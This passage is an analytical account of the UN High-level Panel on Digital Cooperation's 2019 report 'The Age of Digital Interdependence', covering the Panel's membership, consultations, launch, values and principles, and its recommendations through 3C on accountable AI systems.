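# "The Age of Digital Interdependence": the 2019 report of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation

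## How the report was commissioned, written and launched, July 2018 to June 2019

*The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019) is the report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of 20 people from government, business, universities and civil society. The American philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, founder and chairman of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, led the Panel from July 2018 to June 2019. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked its members how governments, companies and others could work together better on digital technology, including artificial intelligence. The Panel made five groups of non-binding recommendations.

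The Panel calls this kind of work "digital cooperation", meaning ways of working together on the societal, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology to increase the benefits to society and limit the harms. The definition is broad, and the Panel did not try very hard to narrow it. Jovan Kurbalija, who ran the Panel's secretariat with the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, joked that an exact definition could have taken nine years instead of nine months. He was speaking at EuroDIG, a European forum on internet policy, which published the transcript as *Digital Cooperation* (2019).

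Much of the report is about the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals for 2030 that the UN's 193 member states endorsed in 2015. They include ending extreme poverty, reducing maternal mortality and achieving universal literacy. Guterres asked in particular how digital cooperation could help achieve them.

Readers of the report also need some knowledge of how the UN and the internet's own institutions work. Most UN negotiation is multilateral, meaning that it takes place between governments, whereas internet policy has largely developed in multi-stakeholder bodies, where companies, engineers, academics and campaigners take part alongside officials. The UN has its own multi-stakeholder body, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which grew out of a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005. Its participants discuss internet policy but take no binding decisions. The IGF is one of many mechanisms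 for digital cooperation. The UN counted 680 of them in 2015, and by the Panel's account there were more than a thousand by 2019.

Governments had argued for years over whether to create new mechanisms for digital cooperation. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that campaigns for internet access and rights, described the deadlock with three partner organisations in their *Open letter on the establishment of the UN Secretary General's High-Level Panel*. Some governments wanted a new UN agency or a global cybersecurity treaty, and others opposed any new mechanism. APC and its partners saw "a huge middle ground" between the two and hoped the Panel would explore it.

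### The mandate

The UN announced the panel on 12 July 2018 in a press release, *Secretary-General appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018). A speaker in Digital Watch's *Process coordination* traced the idea to the IGF's 2017 meeting in Geneva. According to UN News' *UN chief pushes for greater benefits from new technology*, Guterres's team had spent about a year consulting more than 120 member states, along with industry and civil society. Gill said in the same article that governments already treated trade, data and security as contests, and that Guterres hoped to keep this attitude from spreading to digital technology as a whole, where it could get in the way of the SDGs.

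Under its terms of reference, which the report reprints as an annex, the Panel had nine months to deliver "actionable recommendations". Members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or companies, and a small donor-funded secretariat supported them. The Panel had to consult widely, avoid duplicating existing forums, and respect both current UN structures and the prerogatives of states, industry and the technical community.

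These limits left the Panel little room to meet the main request, which was for recommendations on "effective, inclusive, accountable systems of digital cooperation", because it had to leave everyone's existing powers alone. The Panel restricted itself further by promising in its own *Fact Sheet* not to seek new structures or treaties. It eventually sketched three possible designs for global cooperation, one of them an enlarged IGF, and left the choice to later consultation.

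The report appeared eleven months after the announcement, rather than the planned nine, but less than nine months after the Panel first met, in New York on 24 and 25 September 2018.

### Members and donors

Going by the affiliations in the report, seven of the 20 members were executives or entrepreneurs, including Ma and Vinton Cerf, an internet pioneer and vice president of Google. Four were serving or recent ministers, including Nikolai Astrup of Norway. The academics included Jean Tirole, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2014 (Toulouse School of Economics, *UN Secretary-General Appoints New Panel on Digital Cooperation*, 2018). Perhaps three members came from civil society, most clearly Nanjira Sambuli, a Kenyan policy specialist at the World Wide Web Foundation, and Dhananjayan Sriskandarajah, who moved from the civil society alliance CIVICUS to Oxfam GB while the Panel was at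 work. Gill and Kurbalija sat ex officio, which is why some accounts list 22 members.

Eight governments gave the Panel money or help in kind: China, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Norway, Qatar, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. So did the Robert Bosch Stiftung, the Ford Foundation, the Global Challenges Foundation, the UN Foundation and the IGF's secretariat. The Panel did not publish the amounts. Norway, Switzerland and the Emirates each also had a serving or recent minister on the Panel. Alibaba, Nokia, Infosys and Verizon Wireless are listed separately as partners that helped with the consultations, and no company is listed as a donor.

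### The consultation

The panel set out to hear from as many people as it could in the time it had, whereas expert panels usually talk among themselves and then publish, as Kurbalija told EuroDIG. It consulted people in two phases.

In the first phase, which the Panel called the listening phase, members and staff collected concerns and ideas in the autumn of 2018. An open call for contributions ran from October to January and drew 167 written submissions. According to APC's summary of the call, its questions included which values should underpin cooperation, how marginalised groups could take part, and what to improve in areas from data to online human rights. Staff also approached people who are rarely involved in digital policy, including science fiction writers and online gamers.

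Panel members reviewed their progress at a second meeting, in Geneva on 22 and 23 January 2019. By then they had heard from more than 2,000 people and convened seven online discussion groups, according to IISD (2019), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. They also asked the heads of the UN agencies for telecommunications, intellectual property and trade about their experience of digital cooperation. Guterres joined by video link and asked for innovative proposals.

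In the second phase, in the spring of 2019, the Panel did its "road-testing" by showing draft recommendations to outsiders and inviting criticism. According to Kurbalija, there were 40 or 50 digital policy issues, each with its own experts and conferences, so members narrowed the scope to how cooperation should work and discussed particular issues only as far as they helped to explain that.

The Panel counted 125 consultation activities, including 44 policy events, 28 briefings, 22 online meetings with experts and 10 public town halls. More than 4,000 people took part, representing 104 states and over 600 organisations. The organisations included 203 companies, 188 think tanks and universities, 125 civil society groups, 80 international bodies and 33 technical ones. Panel members and staff also visited technology hubs in China, India, Israel, Kenya and Silicon Valley, according to the UN's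 press release on the report.

The Panel's analysis of about 1,200 core participants is a better guide than those totals to who contributed most. Women made up 40% of them and people under 30 only 3%, although by the Panel's figures children under 18 are a third of all internet users. North America and Europe supplied 39% of the core group, all other regions together supplied another 39%, and the rest had a global remit. The Panel conceded that it "did not wholly avoid a skew towards male and Western voices". It added that the results compared well with many similar exercises in the technology sector, but gave no figures for those.

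### Objections to the Panel's make-up

Complaints about the membership began before the Panel first met. In an open letter of September 2018, APC, Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International welcomed the initiative, its gender balance (11 women and nine men), the inclusion of experts new to internet governance, and the decision not to fill the Panel with government representatives. But they were disappointed by the balance between sectors and regions. They thought that business had too much weight, with several members coming from multinationals that had a stake in how the digital world is governed, and that civil society and the global South had too few seats.

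The list of members supports most of this. Business people were the largest group. Only three members came from sub-Saharan Africa and two from Latin America. India had one of the world's largest populations of internet users, but its only member was Gill, who sat ex officio.

The worry about vested interests is harder to settle, but the report gives some grounds for it. It uses Alipay and Taobao, both created by Alibaba, as examples of inclusive finance and inclusive e-commerce. It also describes three approaches to regulating the market power of large platforms and chooses none of them. Neither fact proves that Ma or anyone else steered the text, but both would raise fewer questions if a platform company's chairman had not been at the Panel's head.

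APC and its partners also suspected that Guterres had deliberately left out people from earlier debates on internet governance. They partly sympathised, since those debates had produced no breakthrough, but they feared that the people left out would feel no duty to act on the panel's results. The suspicion looks overstated, since the panel included Cerf and Fadi Chehadé, a former head of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names.

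They also objected to the procedure, arguing that nine months was too short for so large a mandate and that the agenda for the September meeting was not public. They asked the Panel to define digital cooperation, set priorities, call for contributions on specific topics and publish its drafts for comment. Much of this happened in some form. The call for contributions opened the following month, the report contains a definition, and outsiders saw draft recommendations in the spring. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to this, because the terms of reference already required wide consultation. The Panel's membership did not change, and the early fact sheet and the final report list the same 20 people.

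The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, supported the Panel from the start but was concerned that its mandate was unclear and that the selection of its members lacked transparency. The Panel's public explanation was that Secretary-General Guterres had invited 20 experts with a mix of backgrounds, but it did not say how he chose them. The Internet Society was happier with the consultation, and was encouraged that the Panel had drawn on contributions from around the world.

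The Internet Governance Project, a research group, objected to high-level panels in general. It believed that famous members make a panel look effective without making it so, and that the communities concerned have to build lasting cooperation. Even so, it called the Panel's public meetings a good initiative and admitted that many people in internet governance had not bothered to contribute.

### Endorsement without unanimity

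The members endorsed the report as a whole, but not all of them supported every recommendation. The Panel said so in the summary, the introduction and the chapter of recommendations, but gave few details.

The report records two disagreements among members. They had "divergent views" on digital identity systems, which can bring public services to people without legal papers but can also help a government target its critics. They also disagreed about the structure and operation of the three designs for global cooperation, and some thought that strengthening existing agencies would deal with many of the problems. At EuroDIG, Kurbalija also recalled "sometimes heated debate" over digital public goods, meaning software, data and content that anyone may use and adapt. He said part of the difficulty was that people from different professions had trouble understanding one another.

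Neither the report nor Kurbalija's account names any dissenters or gives the number of members who opposed a particular recommendation, so readers can't tell a proposal with 20 supporters from one with 12. That information would have been useful to governments deciding which proposals to take up.

### The launch on 10 June 2019

The launch took place on a Monday at UN headquarters in New York. In the morning Gates and Ma handed the report to Guterres, and the three then talked on camera, according to the UN video service's footage notes in UNifeed's *UN / GUTERRES GATES MA* (2019). The webcast was scheduled for 10:45 to 11:30, with the broadcaster Femi Oke as moderator, according to the announcement carried in Domain Mondo's *Launch of the Report of the High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019).

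Guterres spoke mostly about inequality. He said the wealth from globalisation had not trickled down to everybody, as people had expected. Digital technology was the only way to make a "quantum leap" in development, he said, but half the world was still offline. He expected more conflict and mistrust without heavy investment in inclusion.

Gates argued that women need digital skills to use services such as mobile money. She said a woman in remote Malawi who can save a dollar or two a day improves her family's health and education. She also said women need a "seat at the table" as creators of society, and pointed out that female entrepreneurs received just 6% of venture capital for digital start-ups, as reported in UN News' *UN makes 'declaration of digital interdependence', with release of tech report*. On governance, she accepted that people had reason to worry. She said the technology sector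 was starting to govern itself, but that smart regulation was also necessary.

Ma was the most optimistic of the three. He offered Alibaba as evidence that technology makes globalisation more inclusive, saying that 10 million small businesses sold through its platforms and that women were half of the most effective sellers. He claimed that most fear of the internet came from rich economies that wanted to "hold on to yesterday". He urged governments to invest in digital infrastructure, and called for schools to teach creativity because children would have to compete with robots and artificial intelligence.

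At the press briefing that followed, Astrup, by now Norway's minister of digitalisation, told reporters that inclusion was central to the report, according to UNifeed's *UN / DIGITAL COOPERATION REPORT* (2019). He said technology could make a decisive contribution to the SDGs only as part of a broader set of measures, and that people needed literacy and digital skills as well as an affordable connection. He also wanted governments to strengthen the application of international law to cyberspace. A photograph in Xinhua's *UN-appointed panel calls for cooperation to harness benefits, avoid harms* (2019) shows Cerf speaking at the briefing too.

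That afternoon, the General Assembly held an informal briefing on the report for member states in the Trusteeship Council Chamber. Guterres was harsher than he had been in the morning. According to the UN's published text of his speech, he called the systems for governing digital technology "old, fragmented and reactive" and said the international community was failing in its responsibilities. The telephone had reached about eight million people 25 years after its invention, while the internet had reached more than four billion 25 years after the invention of the web. He took some hope from the fact that earlier governments had agreed on acceptable uses of nuclear technology, biotechnology and space flight at times of great tension. He promised to study the report and then draw up a roadmap for the UN's own role.

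It is less certain who else spoke. The provisional programme, the UN General Assembly's *Briefing on the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019), scheduled Astrup, Cerf and Sambuli to present the recommendations before a discussion with member states. APC (2019) confirmed that Panel members took part but did not name them.

Deborah Brown, speaking for APC, thanked the Panel for its openness and welcomed its call for a review of how human rights apply to new technology. She warned that none of the three designs could succeed without a great deal of political will. She also asked what consultations the Panel had planned, how civil society could join them, and how the findings would reach the people most affected in language they could follow.

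## What the report means by digital interdependence, and its nine values

One argument runs through the report's five chapters. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation argues in the first chapter that people, companies and states now depend on one another through digital technology. It applies this idea to the economy in the second chapter and to human rights, trust and security in the third. The fourth chapter covers the bodies meant to deal with problems in these areas and why they fall short, and the fifth contains the recommendations.

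The report's later proposals depend heavily on the claim in Chapter 1, because a government or company that could manage digital technology well by itself would have little reason to adopt them.

### The case for interdependence

The Panel begins by noting that computing power has become cheap, billions of people and devices have come online, and huge volumes of digital content cross borders. Benefits and harms cross borders too. Small firms can sell abroad, and people the banks ignored can save money by phone, but hatred, fraud and malicious software spread by the same routes. One of the Panel's examples is NotPetya, malware that caused havoc in 2017 and cost the shipping firm Maersk alone an estimated $250 million.

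The Panel thinks that many of the thousand or more existing mechanisms for digital cooperation do their technical work well but can't keep up with the economic, social and ethical effects of technology. They also overlap. One body may treat a question about data as a matter of technical standards, another as a matter of trade, and a third as a matter of human rights. The Panel gives the example of ICANN, which was unprepared when the EU's data protection law required it to keep the details of some domain-name owners private. The Panel suggests that better coordination between fields might have helped.

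The report concludes that governments should strengthen multilateral cooperation, which has come under severe strain and whose erosion the Panel calls dangerous. It also concludes that multi-stakeholder work has to complement this cooperation. Only governments can make laws, but they need companies, engineers, academics and civil society to help them assess the technology's effects and develop shared norms and standards. On fairness, the Panel adds that important decisions have often been made behind closed doors, without the people they affect most.

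The Panel defines digital cooperation but never formally defines digital interdependence, so readers have to infer the meaning from how it uses the term, which varies. In Chapter 1 the word mostly describes people and countries joined in "an ever-expanding digital web". It also describes civil society, companies and governments, which need one another's help to manage technology. In Chapter 4 the Panel writes of interdependencies among policy issues, since a rule about data, for example, can also affect trade and privacy. Few people would deny that policy issues overlap, but it is much less obvious that a powerful state or company needs everyone else. The step from connection to dependence is weak because networks can connect two parties without either needing the other.

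### Unequal dependence

Political scientists had studied interdependence for decades before the Panel met. In *Power and Interdependence*, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished between sensitivity and vulnerability. A country is sensitive if events abroad hurt it before it can change its policies, and vulnerable if they keep hurting it afterwards because it has no good alternative. A country whose hospitals keep their records with a foreign cloud company is sensitive to a rise in the company's prices, but it is vulnerable only if it can't move the records elsewhere. Two countries are rarely equally vulnerable, and the one that needs the relationship less can use this to get its way.

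Farrell and Newman (2019) went further in *Weaponized Interdependence*, published the same summer as the Panel's report. They argue that global networks tend to become lopsided because new members join where there are already many connections. Money and information end up passing through a few hubs, most of them in rich countries and above all in the United States. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

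One of Farrell and Newman's two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. When the United States and its allies agree, they can obtain information from SWIFT and exclude a country from it. The other case is the internet, where Farrell and Newman found that the United States could collect information even without its allies' consent but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off. The Panel's report mentions SWIFT only as a system that hackers manipulated in 2016 to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and does not discuss what the states with authority over SWIFT could do.

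Keohane and Nye, however, expected new hubs to emerge and networks to become less lopsided over time. Nye has also argued that states with entangled computer systems are less likely to attack one another, because they might damage themselves. The Panel makes a similar point about cyber weapons, which others can turn against the state that developed them. Farrell and Newman answer that key economic networks have become more centralised. Both views may be right about different things. Malware endangers nearly everyone, including the strong, whereas a payment system or a cloud service can leave one side far more exposed than the other.

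In Chapter 2, the Panel explains that large platforms attract new users because they already have so many. But it treats this as a problem for competition policy and does not consider what it means for the idea that everyone depends on everyone else.

Mutual dependence alone, then, gives the stronger party only a weak reason to cooperate. The Panel's best answer is in Chapter 3's passage on trust. The Panel points out that Cold War rivals worked together on a few shared interests, such as non-proliferation and regional stability, and that this led to more openness and a little trust. It suggests that governments, companies and others could develop a similar habit of cooperation by working together on technical standards, social harms and projects for the SDGs. It cites, among other sources, a 1987 article by Nye on what the United States and the Soviet Union learned from their nuclear rivalry.

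This answer is sensible because it requires only that rivals share some interests. But the comparison with the Cold War is imperfect. Each superpower could destroy the other, so neither could safely walk away. A state or company that controls an important hub risks much less by leaving a meeting on standards. The Panel also wants mechanisms to penalize those who break agreements, but does not explain who would penalize the most powerful.

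### Digital sovereignty in Europe, 2025 and 2026

Some later European documents, though not written in reply to the Panel, offer a useful contrast because they start from the premise that digital dependence is unequal. The *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) describes digital sovereignty as the ability of the EU and its member states to act autonomously and choose their own solutions, while still working with global partners where possible. It calls for protecting Europe's most sensitive data from outside interference and suggests using public procurement to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. It rejects protectionism and calls self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable". In Keohane and Nye's terms, the Declaration accepts that Europe will remain sensitive to what others do but aims to reduce its vulnerability.

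Fabrizia Benini, a European Commission official, made a similar argument at EuroDIG in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *European Approaches to Digital Sovereignty* (2026). She spoke of the "weaponization of dependencies" and said that Europe relied dangerously on others for everything from cloud services to AI models, because it had found it easier to buy technology than to build it. She proposed managing interdependence with trusted countries and giving people a real choice of provider, including the ability to take their data elsewhere. Anna Neves, who works for the Portuguese government, preferred "strategic autonomy" to "sovereignty", which she associated with nations and flags. Benini defended the stronger word, saying that democratic self-government was at stake.

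The practical difference is that the Panel addressed its appeal to everybody, whereas the Berlin signatories want openness towards partners who share the EU's values.

### The Declaration of Digital Interdependence

Chapter 1 ends with the Declaration of Digital Interdependence, a pledge of fewer than 200 words that the Panel invites all stakeholders to join. It begins by describing humanity as in "the foothills of the digital age" and lists four risks: dangerous adventurism by states, exploitative behaviour by companies, regulation that stifles innovation and trade, and failure to use technology's potential for human development.

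Some early coverage misreported this. UN News listed "the stifling of necessary regulation" among the risks, which nearly reverses the Panel's meaning. Its headline also credited the Declaration to the UN, although it was the work of 20 people serving in a personal capacity. Digital Watch's *The Age of Digital Interdependence report published* called the Declaration the "Declaration of Digital Independence".

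The mistake about regulation matters because the Panel's wording leans towards business here. Elsewhere the Panel wants a path between over-regulation and complete laissez-faire. The Declaration warns explicitly of bad regulation but not of too little, though its reference to exploitative companies presumably implies that some rules are necessary.

The report's central claim is that no individual, institution, corporation or government "alone can or should manage digital developments". "Can" and "should" need separate arguments. Nobody controls digital technology as a whole, but single actors can do a great deal by themselves. The EU's data protection law affected ICANN's policies, as the Panel notes, and governments ordered 188 internet shutdowns in 2018. The case for "should" is stronger, because even if one government or company could decide for everyone, the people affected would have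 had no part in the decisions.

Those who join the Declaration commit to building on shared values and collaborating in new ways, toward a future in which affordable technology supports growth and opportunity, reduces inequality, strengthens peace, protects the environment, preserves human agency and advances human rights. Few governments or companies would object to these aims. The pledge contains no specific duties, deadlines or means of checking, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken it. The Panel's recommendations don't mention the Declaration.

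### The nine values

The "shared values" of the Declaration are presumably the nine that the Panel lists a page earlier, with a short explanation of each.

| Value | What the Panel means by it |
|---|---|
| Inclusiveness | Leaving no one behind, with opportunity, access and outcomes as equal as possible, in order to achieve the SDGs |
| Respect | Respect for human rights and dignity, diversity, the security of personal data and devices, and national and international law |
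| Human-centredness | The greatest benefit to humans, who remain responsible for decisions |
| Human flourishing | Sustainable economic growth, the social good and opportunities for self-realisation |
| Transparency | Open access to information and operations |
| Collaboration | Open standards and systems that work together |
| Accessibility | Affordable, simple and reliable devices and services for the widest possible range of users |
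| Sustainability | Progress towards a zero-carbon, zero-waste economy that leaves future generations able to meet their needs |
| Harmony | Use of technology by governments and businesses in ways that earn trust and don't exploit or worsen divisions and conflicts |

Some of these values are narrower than they sound. Collaboration, for instance, refers to technical compatibility, not to how governments and companies should treat each other. Respect is very broad and includes respect for both human rights and national law, which can conflict. For example, a government could follow its own law in ordering an internet shutdown and still violate its citizens' human rights.

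The executive summary gives a shorter list of examples: inclusiveness, respect, human-centredness, human rights, international law, transparency and sustainability. It lists human rights and international law separately, whereas the full list puts them under respect. Anyone who reads only the summary will get a more legal impression of the Panel's values and will not see harmony or human flourishing mentioned.

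According to a note in the report, the values came from suggestions in the Panel's call for contributions, from discussions with experts, and from a "recent surge of interest" in digital ethics. The Panel cites five documents as examples of that interest:

- the Asilomar Principles for AI, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017;
- a World Economic Forum white paper on values, ethics and innovation (2018);
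- the Montreal Declaration for a responsible development of AI (2018);
- the World Wide Web Foundation's Contract for the Web;
- the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by the EU's expert group on artificial intelligence (2019).

Three of the five are about AI, and all of them come from organisations based in Europe or North America. The Panel does not trace any value to a particular source, so it's hard to tell how much the consultation changed the list.

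In Chapter 4 the Panel discusses how to put values into practice. It thinks they are most useful where law has limited reach, for example when a technology is new and nobody can predict its long-term effects. Universities could encourage engineers and executives to adopt professional codes similar to the Hippocratic Oath. Companies could reward staff for following the values, use them when assessing risks, and bring in outside auditors.

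### Fourteen operating principles

The values describe what digital cooperation is for, and an annex sets out 14 principles for how the cooperating bodies should work, based partly on experience with earlier internet governance processes. Decisions should seek consensus, involve diverse interests, and take place as locally as possible and across many specialised centres. Communities should be free to apply norms in their own way. Taking part should be easy, and processes should be open, quick to respond and receptive to new ways of cooperating. Roles should be clear, results should be measurable, and some means of redress should be available. Power should be balanced across sectors, without top-down central control. Decisions should serve the public interest and not lock in particular technologies.

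Some words appear in both lists with different meanings. Accessibility as a value is about affordable devices and services, while as a principle it is about how easily people can join policy discussions.

The principles are more controversial than the values because they rule out some positions. A government that wanted one powerful UN agency for digital technology could accept all nine values, but not the principle against centralised control. That principle is also the closest the Panel comes to addressing unequal power, although it applies to decision-making bodies and not to the networks themselves. Some of the principles are also in tension with each other, since bodies that seek consensus among everyone concerned seldom respond quickly.

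### Comments on the values, and a hard case

Published comments on the values were mostly friendly, but commentators wanted more precision. *Towards a Global Framework for Cyber Peace and Digital Cooperation* (Kleinwächter, Kettemann and colleagues, 2019) includes an essay, written by three of its editors for the IGF's 2019 meeting, that calls the values "interesting and sensible". The three editors thought, however, that a Declaration of Digital Interdependence should define the values clearly, and that the UN should endorse it as an addition to existing human rights documents. Such a declaration would have carried much more weight than the Panel's pledge.

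EuroDIG also invited comments in 2019, including on the operating principles. Zankova, in *Comments by “Media 21” Foundation, Bulgaria*, welcomed the report's principles as common ground for action but called the strategy "more visionary than real at the moment". She asked for definitions of multilateralism and multi-stakeholderism, which she thought were hollow words in much of central and eastern Europe, and proposed a glossary of digital cooperation. She also wanted a second report on regulation, because governments were making more and more rules without coordination, which was causing conflicts across borders.

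The Panel's disagreement about digital identity systems illustrates that better definitions would not have solved every problem. More than a billion people have no official way to prove who they are, and may be unable to vote, open a bank account, own land or get health care. A digital identity could help with all of this. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that such systems could add between 3% and 13% to the output of the seven countries it studied. In Estonia, people can use their digital identity for more than 2,000 online government services. The values of inclusiveness, accessibility and human flourishing all seem to favour such systems.

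Respect may count against a digital identity system, because the system can help a government target civil society or exclude a group from benefits, and one data breach can expose millions of people. Collaboration also carries a risk, since connecting the system to banks, clinics and welfare offices makes it more useful but also makes it easier to track a person across them.

As safeguards, the Panel proposed that countries hold a broad national conversation before introducing a digital identity system, keep enrolment voluntary, offer workable alternatives to people who opt out, and monitor and correct misuse. Offering alternatives is perhaps the most important safeguard, because a citizen depends on the state's identity system far more than the state depends on any one citizen. It is also difficult, because people without any papers have nothing to fall back on, and opting out becomes harder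 as more services require digital identification.

The Panel did not rank the nine values, so they can't be used to determine how much privacy risk is acceptable for a given gain in inclusion. Its members did not agree on an answer either, and in the recommendations they called only for emphasizing principles for the fair and effective use of digital identity.

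## The five groups of recommendations

The report's last chapter contains 11 recommendations in five groups. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation chose its verbs with some care. It "urges" or "calls on" some people to act, but elsewhere it only states a belief or offers support.

| No. | Action | Addressee | Verb | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Give every adult affordable access to digital networks and to digital financial and health services | Nobody named | recommend | 2030 |
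| 1B | Create a platform for sharing digital public goods, talent and data | A broad alliance that includes the UN | recommend | None |
| 1C | Adopt policies for the full digital inclusion of women and marginalised groups, and study the barriers they face | Companies, civil society, governments, development banks and the UN | call on | None |
| 1D | Agree on measures of digital inclusiveness and publish results broken down by sex | The UN, the World Bank and similar bodies, as publishers | believe | None |
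| 2 | Set up regional and global digital help desks | Nobody named | recommend | None |
| 3A | Review how existing human rights agreements apply to new technology | The UN Secretary-General | urge | None |
| 3B | Work with governments, civil society and experts to understand and respond to human rights concerns | Social media companies | call on | None |
| 3C | Make the decisions of AI systems explainable and humans accountable, audit the systems, and keep life and death decisions away from machines | Nobody named | believe | None |
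| 4 | Develop a Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security | Nobody named | recommend | None |
| 5A | Consult on new mechanisms for global cooperation and adopt a Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation | The UN Secretary-General | recommend | 2020 |
| 5B | Take a "systems" approach to cooperation and regulation | Nobody named | support | None |

The two recommendations to the Secretary-General are the easiest to check, because it is clear who must act and whether the review or consultation has started. Anyone could also see whether a platform, a help desk or a written commitment exists, but nobody in particular would be responsible if none appeared. Recommendation 1A is harder to measure than its deadline and coverage of every adult suggest, because the Panel doesn't say what price counts as affordable or who has to provide the services, and the measures that could track progress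 are the subject of a separate recommendation, 1D. Recommendations 3B and 5B are the hardest to check, since a social media company, for example, can nearly always say that it is responding to concerns.

The UN's press release obscured these differences. It rewrote beliefs as instructions, such as "Establish and use metrics for digital inclusiveness", and shortened Recommendation 3C, leaving out the audits and the rule about life and death decisions.

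### An inclusive digital economy and society

The first group is based on Chapter 2, where the Panel argues that internet access is necessary for development but not enough. In developing countries, the share of people online grew from 14.5% in 2008 to 45.3% in 2018, but growth had recently slowed, most of all in the poorest countries. Companies preferred to build networks in towns, where they earned a better return. According to one index, mobile data had become more expensive relative to income in nearly half the countries covered.

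Recommendation 1A combines networks with services because many people had a phone but lacked the services that would make it useful. About a billion mobile phone owners, for example, had no access to financial services. The Panel's best-known example of a solution is M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile money service that Vodafone launched in 2007 with some donor funding. It was meant for clients of small-loan schemes, but Kenyans soon found that it was a cheap way to send money to each other. Chapter 2 gives less support for including health services, which it discusses mainly in terms of pooling medical records.

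The Panel mentions paying for the networks through fees on existing operators and through advance market commitments, in which governments or other funders promise to buy a service once someone has built it. It also describes Mankosi, a South African community of 6,000 people who built a solar-powered network with the help of a university.

Recommendations 1C and 1D follow from the finding that internet access is unequal even where it is affordable. About 12% more men than women used the internet, and in many places the gap persisted even though women's incomes and education had risen. The Panel therefore considered social attitudes as well as price, and asked technology companies to employ and promote more women and to act against online harassment. Most countries did not collect data on internet access by sex, so they could not tell whether such efforts worked. In explaining 1D, the Panel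 suggested that development banks consider digital inclusion when they approve and evaluate projects, which could give borrowers a reason to care about the measures.

Chapter 2 also covers schools, insecure work, tax, trade and competition. None of these has a recommendation of its own.

### How the Panel arrived at 1B

The Panel argues most fully for Recommendation 1B, starting from the problem that information is missing or scattered. Only 73% of children under five had their births registered, according to a 2018 UN report, and only 11 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had poverty data from surveys done after 2015. Existing data is often held in systems that don't work together. The Panel thought researchers could learn much more by pooling data on health, farming or the environment, and pointed out that combined patient records had been crucial to containing Ebola in West Africa.

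Software and teaching materials are also scattered, and they too can be digital public goods if they have few restrictions on sharing and reuse. The name comes from economics, where a public good is something anyone can use without leaving less for others, such as street lighting.

The Panel had two models in mind, the India Stack and the Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP). The India Stack is a set of online standards, managed by the Indian government, for payments, digital identity and other functions. Public agencies and companies can build services on it without creating these parts themselves. The Panel links it to 300 million new bank accounts in three years, but does not separate the effect of the standards from that of the government's own campaign to open accounts. MOSIP provides open code that any country can adapt for its own identity system.

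The Panel believed the world lacked a single "go to" place for finding, building and funding digital public goods. It recommended that governments, companies, international organisations, citizen groups and philanthropists form an alliance to create one. The alliance could set minimum criteria for digital public goods and put users in touch with people who could help with investment and implementation.

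The argument works better for software than for data, because copying a program takes nothing away from anyone, while pooling health records can expose patients. The Panel recognized this risk and said that shared data would need rules on access, common technical standards and privacy safeguards. It suggested starting with trial projects on problems such as Alzheimer's disease and hypertension, but did not say who would run the platform or pay for it. Both its models also involve digital identity, on which its members disagreed.

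### Help desks for governments and others

During its consultations, the Panel heard that many regulators and legislators did not understand digital technology well enough to make policy, deal with companies or explain the issues to the public. Some governments, including those of Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, already trained their officials. Recommendation 2 would extend this kind of help to countries with fewer resources, and to small companies and civil society.

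The Panel proposes regional help desks, which bodies such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could run with the UN's regional commissions. Staff would do research, train people, answer requests for advice and recommend products, including licensed ones. A global help desk would coordinate the regional ones. The regional design is sensible because the Panel found that what works in one country may fail in another. The product recommendations are riskier, since staff would also "coordinate closely with the private sector", and the Panel proposes no rules on conflicts of interest.

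### Human rights and social media

Governments wrote most of the main human rights treaties before the internet existed. The Panel insists that these rights apply online as they do offline, but admits that how they apply is often far from obvious. Courts and legislators had begun to work this out separately. For example, India's Supreme Court had ruled on what the right to privacy means in a digital context, and Nigerian legislators had drafted a bill on digital rights. In Recommendation 3A, the Panel does not ask for new rights or a new treaty, but urges the Secretary-General to organise a review across all UN agencies of how existing rights apply to digital technology, and to invite the public, companies and governments to contribute.

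Recommendation 3B is about companies whose decisions affect millions of people across borders. The Panel's examples include the live streaming of mass shootings in New Zealand and incitement against an ethnic minority in Myanmar. One person it interviewed said companies can struggle to understand a local conflict quickly enough to respond, and might welcome expert help from the UN or others.

The Panel describes recommendation 3B in two different ways. According to Chapter 3, it calls on social media companies to put in place procedures and staff to prevent violations or correct them quickly. In the recommendation itself, the Panel asks companies only to work with others to "fully understand and respond to concerns", and doesn't mention procedures or staff. The version in Chapter 3 would have been much easier to check.

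### Artificial intelligence in recommendation 3C

Recommendation 3C covers what the Panel calls autonomous intelligent systems, meaning AI systems that make or carry out decisions without a human taking each one. The Panel's main worries about them were discrimination and responsibility. A system trained on incomplete or biased data can repeat the bias when it helps decide who gets a home loan or health care, often too subtly for anyone to notice. Legal systems rest on the assumption that someone can trace a decision back to a person, and people might use an autonomous system to avoid blame for what it does.

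The recommendation asks different things of designers, auditors and states, although it is not explicitly addressed to any of them. Designers should build systems so that their decisions can be explained and humans can be held accountable for their use. Auditors and certification bodies should monitor whether the systems comply with engineering and ethical standards. States should help write those standards, because the Panel wanted both multilateral and multi-stakeholder work on them. Audits therefore depend on standards that the Panel expected others to develop. The Panel did not say whether audits should be compulsory or what should happen to a system that fails one.

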